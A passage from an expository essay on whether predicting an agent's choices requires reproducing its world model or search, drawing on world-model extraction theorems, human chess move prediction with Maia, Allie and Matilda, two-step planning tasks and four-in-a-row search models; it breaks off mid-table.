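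Myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they can reach with their very next action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. An agent that can manage only three sub-goals isn't much more informative. We could ask it about a single push of the door, and our estimate of the probability could be off by up to 0.46.

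The procedure uses only choices, so it works equally well on a predictor. If a predictor gives the robot's choice for each of these goals, we can extract the same 0.7 from it. This constrains only the information that a surrogate process must contain. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and that the agent might not use one for planning. A table with eleven rows, one for each value of *k*, would pass the test for this door. None of the rows would contain the figure 0.7, but we could work it out from the row where the answer changes from blue to red.

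### When the agent is wrong about its world

The agents we are interested in make systematic mistakes. Suppose the robot acts as if the door opened on only 40% of pushes. With ten pushes, it switches to red at 4 instead of 7. When *k* is 4, it presses red and succeeds 5% of the time, although blue would have succeeded 95% of the time. That puts δ at about 0.95 and raises the maximum error for ten pushes to 0.65, which makes the bound nearly useless.

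Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, which may be wrong. The procedure then recovers that model, so for this robot it would return 0.4. A predictor that matches the robot's mistakes must therefore encode this false figure. It could not have learned the figure from the door, so it must have learned it from the robot's behavior or been given it.

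This assumes that the mistake is in the robot's model. The robot might instead know that the door opens on 70% of pushes but, out of excessive caution, subtract 3 from the number of openings it expects. With ten pushes, it would also switch at 4. We could tell the two robots apart by asking about 20 pushes, since the cautious one would switch at 11 and the misinformed one at 8. But if the cautious robot multiplied its expected number by 4/7 instead, the two would switch at the same point for any number of pushes. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards, the choices determine only the combined effect of the robot's model and its caution.

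Irregular mistakes seem to distort the recovered models less. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its assumptions. The experiment used only one small artificial environment, and it doesn't show what would happen if the errors were all in the same direction.

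### The same choices under new conditions

A model of the present environment may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a different one. In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, two causal models fit the same observations but lead to opposite treatment choices once a drug holds every patient's blood pressure at a set level.

We can see how this happens by going through the patients. There are five equally common types, which an observer can't tell apart. This table shows which treatments work for each:

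| Type | Already at the drug's blood pressure? | Without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | First only | First only | First only |
| 2 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 3 | No | First only | Neither | Second only |
| 4 | No | Second only | First only | Second only |
| 5 | No | Neither | First only | Second only |

The models differ only in their predictions of how types 3, 4 and 5 would respond at a blood pressure those types never normally have, but this difference is enough to reverse the choice of treatment.

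The table also shows where the limits on the system's behavior come from. Types 1 and 2 already have the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the records show how they respond to each treatment at that level. The first treatment works for both types and the second for only one, which adds 20 percentage points to the first treatment's overall advantage. The other three types make up 60% of patients. The system might believe that with the drug the first treatment would work for all of them and the second for none, or the reverse, so its estimate of the overall advantage could be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = +80 points.

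This range widens as the drug moves more patients to an unfamiliar blood pressure. If 90% of patients were already at the drug's level and still contributed an advantage of 20 points, the range would be +10 to +30, and we could be sure the system would stay with the first treatment.

The range widens if the system is imperfect. Bellot and colleagues calculate that it runs from about −55 to +88 points if the system's beliefs about the original conditions can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. They calculate a range of −64 to +82 for a system that has learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure for at least 90% of the patients who recover. If the system knows that something about the patients has changed but we have no idea how it interprets the change, we can't rule anything out from its past behavior.

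These results are compatible with the extraction of world models because the two concern different questions. We can infer from the robot's choices how often the door opens in the building as it is now. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities usually don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent doesn't need to know this until someone interferes with one of the variables.

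### What a prediction costs to compute

The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result about what computers can do in a given time, gives some support to the idea that predicting an agent's hard choices takes as much work as making them. It implies that no general method can predict the answers of arbitrary programs in much less time than the programs take to run. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own answer and then gave the opposite one.

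In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on free will and physics, Aaronson (2013) points out that this is hardly an obstacle to prediction, because the predictor needs only a bit more computing power than the agent. For example, a single program can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps on an input of length *n*, using about *n*^2.0001 steps. But such a simulator runs the agent's algorithm, so the harder question is whether a predictor could succeed by doing less than that.

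A predictor could often use a shortcut for a particular agent. The theorem only rules out a shortcut that works for every program, and some programs do unnecessary work. Suppose an agent adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time but always stops one number early, so it gets 499,500 instead of 500,500. A predictor can get the same wrong answer by multiplying 1,000 by 999 and halving the result, and the same formula works for a list of any length.

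Some human mistakes also take little computation to predict. Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote that asked people to press either of two keys in any order they liked. It looked at the last few presses, checked which key had usually followed that pattern before, and predicted that key. It was right about 70% of the time, because people are bad at producing random sequences. We don't know how much better a perfect predictor would have done, so this doesn't show that the program matched anyone's error distribution. But it did exploit a human weakness with a method that is presumably nothing like how people choose keys.

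A predictor can also do much of its computation in advance. The theorem applies to a fixed program that has to handle inputs of every length, and it counts the steps taken after the input arrives. If the set of situations is finite, someone can compute all the answers beforehand and store them in a lookup table, which then responds quickly. Training a network can similarly use far more computation than any single prediction. A network with a small, fixed amount of computation per prediction could therefore match an agent that thinks for much longer, if training has produced a shortcut or the network has enough memory to store the necessary information.

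A predictor that needs as much computation as the agent might still use a different algorithm. Suppose an agent can take ten actions in any of 20 rooms and plans three steps ahead by checking all 1,000 possible plans. Another program could work backward from the last step, finding the best action in each room at each stage. This takes 600 evaluations and leads to the same choice, as long as there are no ties. Both programs search, so both contain a planner, but their similar amounts of computation don't establish that.

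An accurate predictor may therefore need certain information and some computation, but none of these results shows that it must follow the agent's steps. The robot that believes its door opens on 40% of pushes might choose a button by calculating the probability of every possible number of openings and adding them up. A predictor could instead multiply the number of pushes by 0.4 and predict red whenever *k* is at least the result. For any number of pushes divisible by five, it would predict the robot's choice correctly at every value of *k*, including those where the robot is wrong about the door. The predictor needs the figure 0.4 in some form, and it has to do some arithmetic because no finite table could cover every number of pushes, but it doesn't have to consider the possible numbers of openings or their probabilities.

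## Predicting human blunders in chess

A line of arithmetic could reproduce the mistakes of the robot at its sticky door. Chess players are harder to predict, and they do at least some of their thinking by search. If they blunder because they don't look far enough ahead, a chess program that looks the same number of moves ahead might make the same blunders. Researchers can test this on the more than one billion games people have played on Lichess, a website that records every move, the players' ratings and the time on their clocks.

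### How researchers score a prediction

The task is to predict which move a player of a given rating made in a given position. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The average on Lichess is about 1500, and around a tenth of players are above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Researchers usually leave out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock and the first few moves of each game, which many players know by heart.

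The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the predictor's most probable move is the one the player made. It is a poor measure of how well a system predicts mistakes. Suppose players of some rating find the best move in a position 40% of the time and play each of three bad moves 20% of the time. A predictor with exactly these probabilities would name the best move and be right 40% of the time. A perfect chess program, which never makes a mistake, would also be right 40% of the time. A program that always chose one of the bad moves would be right only 20% of the time. (This is also one reason why a model that always plays its most probable move can be stronger than the people it learned from.)

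Log loss does distinguish the perfect predictor from the perfect player. The predictor's log loss is 1.92 bits, the entropy of the players' choices. The perfect player's log loss is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to moves that people often play. Most published comparisons, however, use accuracy.

### Engines that look less far ahead

Chess programs are now far stronger than any human, so websites weaken them by limiting how far ahead they search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether this also makes them err like people. The study used Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, which at the time scored positions with rules written by human experts. It limited Stockfish's search to each depth from 1 to 15, where a depth of 1 is a single move by one player, and tested each version on nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one set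 for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900.

The weakened engines matched only 33% to 41% of the moves. The deepest search gave the best predictions for players of almost every rating, including fairly weak ones whom it would easily beat. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, so none played like a weak player in particular. Accuracy did not rise steadily with depth. For 1900-rated players, it was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15.

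*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) later compared different depths and found that depth made little difference for weaker players. Accuracy rose from 36.2% at depth 3 to 36.9% at depth 15 for players rated up to 1600, and from 40.7% to 44.6% for players above 2000.

A shallow Stockfish is therefore a bad model of human error, but people might still blunder because they search too little. Limiting Stockfish's depth removes only one of several differences between its search and a person's. A person following one line of play for ten moves might overlook a simple capture in another line that Stockfish won't miss at depth 3. Stockfish also scores positions differently than people do.

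McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried Leela, an open-source engine that combines search with a neural network and learned chess by playing against itself. They weakened it by using versions from earlier in its training. The best version matched 46% of human moves, but again none was specific to a particular skill level. A version of medium strength matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

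### A network that learned from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built their own system, Maia, by adapting Leela's network and training it to predict the next move in human games. They trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia does no explicit search. Each network receives the position and the last six moves by each player, and it outputs a probability for every possible next move.

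The networks' best scores ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and each network did best on players close to the rating it was trained on. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, reached 46%, matching Leela's best result.

This shows that a model can predict human moves better than engines that search, even if it does no explicit search itself. Search might still help with prediction, though, because the comparison also involved different data and different goals. Stockfish and Leela were built to win rather than to match human moves, as Maia was.

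Maia was also better than Leela at predicting bad moves, including blunders, though both did better on good moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict only whether the next move will be a blunder, which they define as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Half of the moves in their test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when it was given only the board, with no help from an engine's search. Extra information, such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation of the position, raised this to 71.7%.

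Networks trained specifically to predict blunders did far better at it than Maia itself. Maia's move probabilities therefore seem to have missed some of what is predictable about mistakes, although Maia predicted human moves more accurately than any other model available at the time.

Some positions recur often enough to count how many players blunder in them. For these positions, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered. This is closer to a test of the error distribution, but only for players as a group. Almost all of these positions come from the beginning or end of a game.

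Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Tang and colleagues measured an average perplexity (2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits) of 4.07, against 4.67 for the best of the original networks, so log loss fell from about 2.2 to 2.0 bits per move. Maia-2 generally gave a higher probability to the moves people had played, and its advantage was larger for mistakes than for the best moves. So a network with no explicit search can get better at predicting errors as its design and data improve. Tang and colleagues still found bad moves harder to predict than good ones, presumably because there are many ways to go wrong and people are trying to avoid all of them.

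### Adding search to the same network

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran a cleaner test of whether search matters by adding it to Maia, a network that already predicts people's moves well. They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method Leela uses. In each pass, called a rollout, the program follows a promising line of play from the current position, evaluates the position it reaches and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. Ten rollouts lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference.

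However, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result with the same Maia networks. They tuned how closely the search stayed to the network's predictions. At each step of a rollout, the program follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + *c* × human probability × √(total visits) / (visits to this move + 1)

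The human probability comes from Maia, and the constant *c* sets its weight. Each move's new predicted probability is its final share of the visits.

Suppose Maia gives one move a probability of 60% and another 40%, but the second leads to better positions, worth 0.6 on average instead of 0.5. After 50 rollouts with *c* at 5, the first move gets about 57% of the visits, a small correction to Maia's prediction. With *c* at 0.5, it gets about 29%, so the search reverses Maia's ranking of the two moves.

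This table shows the percentage of moves that each Maia network predicted correctly, for players in its own rating band, with 50 rollouts:

| Players' rating | No search | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

Adding a little search improves the predictions, but adding a lot makes them worse, which probably explains the loss in the original Maia experiment. The best setting raises accuracy by 0.2 points for the weakest players and 1.1 for the strongest. Predicting the strongest players also works best with more weight on the search. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because stronger players plan more deeply. They also report that search improved log loss as well as accuracy after they processed the visit counts, so the benefit isn't limited to picking the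 most probable move.

But the gains could come from search correcting the network's weaknesses, whether or not the search resembles what people do. Search makes almost any network play better chess, and with some settings the combined system beat the plain network in more than 90% of games while also predicting people more accurately. Jacob and colleagues think Maia 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. If so, anything that removes its mistakes should improve its predictions of those people. Consistent with this, search helped each network even more when it was predicting players rated above the ones it had learned from.

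### The same accuracy at very different strengths

Allie, the system in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), shows how much move matching can miss. Its network predicts a player's next move, how long the player will think about it and who will win the game. The full version also searches, using more rollouts in positions where it predicts the player will think longer.

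Search barely changed Allie's accuracy, which was 55.7% without it and 55.9% with it. It began to help only with players rated about 2300 or higher. Search had a much larger effect on how closely Allie matched its opponents' strength. Zhang and colleagues had their systems play 7,483 games on Lichess against 2,412 people, with Allie set to imitate each opponent's level. On average, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by 127 rating points without search and by 49 with it. Most of the mismatch without search was against highly rated opponents. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Against opponents rated 1100, the version without search was closer, at 1134 compared with 1196.

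Two systems can match the same number of moves and differ this much in strength because a single blunder can lose a game. The version without search chose its moves at random according to its predicted probabilities. If it gave losing blunders an extra 2% probability on every move, it would have a 55% chance of making at least one such blunder over 40 moves. But its most probable move would usually stay the same, so its accuracy would hardly change.

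This is fairly strong evidence that Allie's network, on its own, had the wrong error distribution for strong players. If its probabilities had been right for 2500-rated players in every position, it should have scored about evenly against them. The players knew they were facing a computer, and Allie's own mistakes could lead to positions that such players rarely reach, but these factors seem unlikely to account for more than 350 points.

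Search fixed most of this, and its timing was important for reaching a human level of play. A version of Allie that always did 50 rollouts searched as much overall and had the same 55.9% accuracy, but it performed at only 2318 against the 2500-rated opponents. We can't tell from accuracy or playing strength which lines people considered, so we don't know whether Allie's search resembled how they used their thinking time.

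Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, then overtook Allie in accuracy without explicit search. On the same 884,049 positions, it matched 57.1% of moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. It is less than a quarter of Allie's size, represents the board as 64 squares, and learns how piece movement connects them. Its largest gains were for very strong players, where earlier systems had seemed to need search. At least for accuracy, then, a better network was a good substitute for Allie's search. These results don't show whether Maia-3 has also closed the gap in playing strength.

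For weaker players, Maia-3's accuracy seems to level off at about 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players' moves are simple to model but too inconsistent to predict any better. Some of that inconsistency was predictable from earlier moves, though. When they gave a small version of Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, and weaker players accounted for most of the gain. The remaining inconsistency could be true randomness, or it could depend on something else missing from Maia-3's input.

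### Engine evaluations for the strongest players

The best evidence that search still helps comes from *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint. Matilda starts with the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, and Stockfish evaluates each one with a search to depth 14. A small second network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities, having learned from human moves how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations.

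For players rated above 3000, Matilda's log loss was 21.9% lower than Maia-3's. Part of that gap arose because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz, in which players have a few minutes for all their moves, while Carlson's test also included rapid, a slower format. On blitz games alone, Matilda's log loss was 18.5% lower.

Below 2800 the gains were only about half a percent, but this doesn't show whether engine evaluations help with these players, because Matilda had no engine data for blitz positions below 2800 and blitz made up almost all of the test there. Matilda did have engine data for rapid games from 2500 upward, and its log loss on rapid games in the 2700–2800 band was 6.8% lower than Maia-3's. But Matilda, unlike Maia-3, had also learned from rapid games, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the engine.

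Carlson isolated the engine's contribution by training two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. He then replaced Stockfish with Lc0, the current Leela engine, which searches in a different way and judges positions with a neural network trained on self-play. The table gives the reduction in log loss from adding each engine's evaluations:

| Players' rating | Full Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Adding Stockfish | Adding Lc0 |
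|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The last two columns come from versions trained on less data than the full system. Most of the gain in those versions came from the engine, since the version without it improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The engine's share of the full system's gain could be different.

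The two engines helped by almost the same amount up to 3000. Above that, Stockfish helped more, though Carlson points out that Lc0's search was much weaker at the settings he used. If Matilda depended on reproducing the player's own search, we would expect the choice of engine to matter a great deal. Deeper searches also made little difference. Carlson had Stockfish search some of the positions again to depth 21, which changed its choice of best move in about a third of them. Giving Matilda these evaluations left its gain almost unchanged below 3000 and increased it by 1.9 percentage points above. The predictor seems to benefit from information about which moves are good, which any strong engine can supply.

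This matters because mistakes are exactly what a strong engine doesn't make. Carlson divided the positions according to whether the player had chosen Stockfish's top move, and whether Maia-3's favorite move was sound or at least a pawn worse than the best one. Adding Stockfish changed the log loss as follows, where a positive number is an improvement:

| | Maia-3's favorite was sound | Maia-3's favorite was refuted |
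|---|---|---|
| Player chose Stockfish's top move | +21.4% | +41.3% |
| Player chose another move | −4.2% | −3.8% |

The engine data improved predictions most in the 886 positions where the intuitive move failed for tactical reasons and the player found the best move instead. Carlson takes this as a sign of human calculation. But when players didn't choose Stockfish's recommended move, the engine data made the predictions slightly worse.

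We should expect gains in the top row and losses in the bottom one from any predictor that shifts probability toward the engine's favorite move, however the players chose their moves. Suppose a predictor raises that move's probability from 50% to 60% and lowers the rest in proportion. It gains 0.26 bits each time the player makes the move and loses 0.32 bits each time the player doesn't, so its predictions improve overall if players make the move more than 55% of the time. The overall improvement still shows that the strongest players find good moves that Maia-3 doesn't expect, but they could find them by calculation or by better intuition.

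The bottom row also includes moves that were not mistakes, since many positions have several good moves and a player who picks the engine's second choice may have lost nothing. Matilda therefore did not directly test whether search helps to predict blunders. A direct test would need a search that fails where the player's does, and both engines were far too strong for that.

Matilda's gains may also come partly from gaps in Maia-3's training. Maia-3 was trained on equal amounts of data for each 100-point rating band up to 2600, but all players above 2600 shared a single band, so its training data may have included too few games by players rated 3000. Carlson trained the version without an engine on more games by strong players, and it hardly improved. But that version only adjusts the output of Maia-3, which stays fixed, so a larger network trained from the start on such games might do better.

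Players rated above 3000 are also hard to study. Carlson found that between 76% and 98% of the moves in his data at this level came from computer accounts or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. He removed those accounts, which left 105 players in the test. Any remaining cheaters would be especially easy to predict with an engine.

He tried the same design on the board game Go, where search evaluations improved predictions of professionals by about 2% but did not improve predictions of amateurs. The gain was similar for games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could learn from superhuman Go programs, so the players were probably not just repeating moves they had memorized from an engine. The comparison with amateurs is less reliable because the Go program evaluated every candidate move for the professionals but only about 35% of them for the amateurs.

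Engine evaluations can also only add information that Maia-3 doesn't already compute. Maia-3 does no explicit search, but its layers might still do something similar, and other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a network from the Leela project. If the Maia networks also look a few moves ahead internally, adding search would help little in predicting players who look no further than that, and would help more with stronger players. We would see the same results if the networks relied on heuristics that were good enough for predicting weak players but failed for strong ones, so prediction accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

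## Planning tasks in the laboratory

Chess leaves the question open partly because nobody can list every way a player might choose a move. Psychologists who study planning use smaller tasks. They write several candidate algorithms as programs, fit each one to a person's choices, and compare how much probability each program assigns to those choices, including the mistakes. The comparison is useful only if the candidates behave differently on the task and include the right algorithm.

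### Two steps and a rare transition

In 2011, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that many labs have since adopted. A person first chooses between two actions, A and B. A usually leads to a state called *a* and B to a state called *b*, but on a random 30% of trials the opposite happens. In either state, the person chooses between two further actions and gets a reward or nothing. The chance of reward for each of these further actions drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person always has something to learn.

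Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* through a rare transition, and gets a reward. A habit learner, which repeats rewarded choices, becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner knows that B is the usual way to reach *b*, so it becomes more likely to switch to B. Researchers call the two strategies model-free and model-based, because only the planner uses a model of where its actions lead.

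| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stays | Stays |
| Rare transition, reward | Stays | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Stays |

The entries are tendencies, since both agents choose with some randomness. Planning is distinguished by a rare transition reversing the effect of a reward. People usually showed a mix of the patterns in the two columns, which researchers interpreted as planning and habit operating at the same time.

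The number of rewards an agent earns doesn't show which of the two it is. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both agents with their best settings, and each got a reward on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. The agents make mistakes at different times, so the argument depends entirely on their patterns of staying and switching.

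### Agents that only look like planners

Animals are unlikely to use a complex strategy that brings them no extra reward, so Akam and colleagues studied a version of the task in which planning increases reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each second-step state offers a single action. The chance of a reward is 80% in one of these states and 20% in the other, and the two chances swap every 50 trials. In this version, a planner gets a reward on 65% of trials and a habit learner on 59%.

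The habit learner now shows the planner's pattern too, even though it ignores the transitions. If A is currently the right choice, it leads to a reward after a common transition 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and to a reward after a rare one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If A is the wrong choice, both figures are 16%. A reward after a rare transition is therefore a sign that the agent chose wrongly. The agent tends to choose wrongly when its preference between the actions is weak, which also makes it more likely to switch on the next trial anyway. When Akam and colleagues added a term to the statistical analysis for whether the choice had been correct, the misleading pattern disappeared.

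Two other agents still resemble a planner after this correction. The first, called reward-as-cue, treats the end of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. It learns to choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. These four rules reproduce every entry in the planner's column, yet the agent never predicts where A or B will lead. It differs from a planner in using only the last trial, whereas a planner also takes earlier trials into account, with gradually declining weight.

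The second, the latent-state agent, continually estimates which second state is currently the good one. If it starts at 50% and gets a reward in *a*, it raises the probability that *a* is the good state to 80%. A second reward in *a* raises it to about 94%, allowing for a 2% chance that the states have swapped. The agent then follows a fixed rule of usually choosing A if *a* is probably good and B otherwise. Its choices looked like a planner's even when the analysis included many earlier trials, and it earned about as much reward.

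| Agent | Last trial only | With the correction | Several trials back | Fitting each agent to the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learner | Passes as a planner | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Reward-as-cue | Passes as a planner | Passes as a planner | Exposed | Exposed |
| Latent-state | Passes as a planner | Passes as a planner | Passes as a planner | Exposed |

Akam and colleagues fitted each agent's program to the choices of every agent, and each agent's own program always fitted its choices best. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, while a person in the original task does about 200 trials. The differences in fit between the planner and the latent-state agent were small, and Akam and colleagues warn that real data may not be enough to tell the two apart.

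The latent-state agent is a more interesting surrogate than Anderson's mimics, which contained the original process, because it never works out what would follow from choosing A. But it has some of the planner's information, and Akam and colleagues regard its estimate of the good state as a form of world model. They describe the two strategies as lying on a spectrum.

They also proposed distinguishing the two agents by reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A usually leads to *b*. Suppose that *a* is the good state and both agents know it. With the probabilities above, choosing A brings a reward 68% of the time before a reversal and 32% of the time after it. A planner that keeps learning the transitions will switch to B, while the latent-state agent will keep choosing A. A more elaborate agent could track four hidden states, one for each combination of good state and transition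 pattern, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that used such reversals for this reason.

Akam and colleagues doubt that these mimics explain most of the human results, because participants do few trials and the experimenters tell them how the task works. But after a lot of extra practice, a demanding second task no longer disrupts people's apparently planned choices. By then, people may have replaced planning with a fixed mapping like the latent-state agent's.

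### Planners with the wrong model

*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) showed that a pure planner can also look like a mixture of planning and habit if it misunderstands the task.

For example, suppose a participant thinks the transitions keep changing. She chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. She concludes that *b* is good, but also that A may now lead there, so she has less reason to switch to B. If she chooses A again, an observer who assumes that she knows the true transitions will attribute her choice to habit. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that updated its beliefs about the transitions after every trial. When it gave most weight to the latest transition, the reward itself affected its choices much more than did the interaction between reward and transition that usually marks a planner.

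Hare and Feher da Silva found evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. With more detailed instructions, people's choices showed little or no sign of habit. An early form of the experiment, presented in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), used a story about magic carpets or spaceships to explain the rare transitions. Those versions had only 21 and 24 participants. Still, if a better explanation of the task removes most of the apparent habit, much of what looked like habit was probably planning with a wrong model.

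As with the robot at the sticky door, an observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs will misjudge its procedure.

### A search model of four-in-a-row

Two steps leave little room for planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, which is too many to memorize, but it is simple enough for a program to imitate the whole process of choosing a move.

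The program scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with space to add more, and multiplying each count by a weight. It also adds some points for pieces near the center. It then improves these scores by best-first search, which always explores the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose a player has two candidate moves with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The program first looks at the opponent's replies to the first move. If the best reply lowers that move's score to 0.3, the second move then has the higher score, so the program explores it next.

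A perfect version of this search would play too well, so the program has three ways of going wrong:

- It prunes moves with low scores, so it can miss a winning sequence that begins with an ugly move.
- It adds random noise to the scores.
- Before each move it randomly drops some of the patterns on the board, which van Opheusden and colleagues interpret as lapses of attention. A player who has dropped the opponent's three in a row won't block it, however far ahead she looks.

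The researchers fitted the weights, noise, drop rate, pruning threshold and search size separately for each of 40 people. The program then predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not seen. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives, some missing one of its parts, and found that predicting people's choices well required the pattern scores, the search and the overlooked patterns.

Data that were not used to fit the program give better evidence that people do something like this. The size of the program's search on each move correlated with how long the person took (0.35 on average). In another experiment, the squares in its search correlated with where ten players looked (0.54). There is no obvious reason to expect either result if people use a heuristic that goes straight from the board to a move. Both correlations are moderate, however, and other search algorithms might predict the data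 equally well.

### Does the model measure depth?

Van Opheusden and colleagues used the fitted program to study what changes as people improve. Thirty people played five sessions, and their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Planning depth here means the length of the best line in the program's search. The players also overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, and the researchers attribute 36 of those to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

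An estimate like this could be an artifact, because a player who learns to value a pattern more highly might choose the same moves as one who has started to look further ahead. The standard check is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate games with a known depth and known weights, fit the program to them, and compare the fitted values with the known ones. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that the method recovers depth and distinguishes it from the weights. When they gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it reflects the amount of thinking.

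Parameter recovery assumes that the program is right apart from its settings. If people use a pattern that the program lacks, learning that pattern might still look like deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, though the link between depth and skill held up in the alternative versions they tried. The estimates of absolute depth are less reliable. The program puts people's depth at four to six moves, which is more than people report or earlier studies found. One reason is that the program decides at random when to stop searching and often continues when further search no longer affects its choice.

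### What the search model misses

A program can predict more accurately than 22 others and still fall far short of the best possible prediction. To measure this gap, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained networks to predict moves from the board alone, using almost 11 million games from the mobile app (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023). They enlarged the networks until the predictions stopped improving, then used the accuracy of the largest one as an estimate of how predictable people are.

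That network matched 41.7% of moves and the search model 34.9%, with log losses of 1.87 and 2.17 per move, respectively. The search model did worse here than in the laboratory, perhaps partly because it used the same settings for everyone. As with the Maia networks in chess, a system with no explicit search predicted moves better.

The network was also a better guide to the search model's faults than the raw data were. After the opening, most positions occurred only once. There were 2.7 million positions in which the search model's favorite was not the move the person made, and many of these moves were simply unpredictable slips. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore looked for positions where the search model's probabilities differed most from the network's, which had already averaged out much of that randomness. They sorted the worst cases by hand and found three patterns:

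| What people do | Change to the search model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open in a corner, especially the top left | Extra value for corners on the first move | Very small improvement |
| Block an immediate threat | Extra weight on such threats | Clear improvement |
| Build or block rows that have no room to reach four | Count these rows as patterns | No further improvement |

The second pattern is that the search model often ignored an immediate loss. The blocking move did nothing to advance the player's own position, so it got a low score and the pruning rule discarded it before the search reached it. People don't systematically make this mistake. Although the model included both search and lapses, its error distribution was wrong in these positions, and years of tuning had not revealed the fault.

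The changes reduced log loss by 0.03, about a tenth of the 0.30 gap. The rest could come from missing patterns, a different kind of search or something else. The network's better score shows that there is more to explain, but not that people choose without searching.

### Searches that language models write out

Researchers can't see people's searches, so they have to infer them from the moves people make. But many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can read their searches. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another language model turned each reasoning text into a tree of the moves the player considered, the replies to them, and so on. A person also made trees from 140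 of the texts. The model's tree matched the person's exactly for 75% of them, and most of the others were off by a single move.

Chen and colleagues then compared four models of how a move is chosen, which differ in how they use the tree. All four score positions with the same kind of pattern count and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax. The full-tree model works backward from the ends of the tree, assuming that each side picks its best option. The myopic model scores only the position right after each candidate move. The discount model takes a weighted average of these two scores, with weight γ on the full-tree score. The no-tree model scores every legal move, whether or not the text mentions it.

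For example, a player might have two candidate moves. The first scores 3 at first but falls to −1 after the opponent's best reply, while the other starts at 1 and falls to 0.5.

| Model | Value of first move | Value of second move | Probability of first move |
|---|---|---|---|
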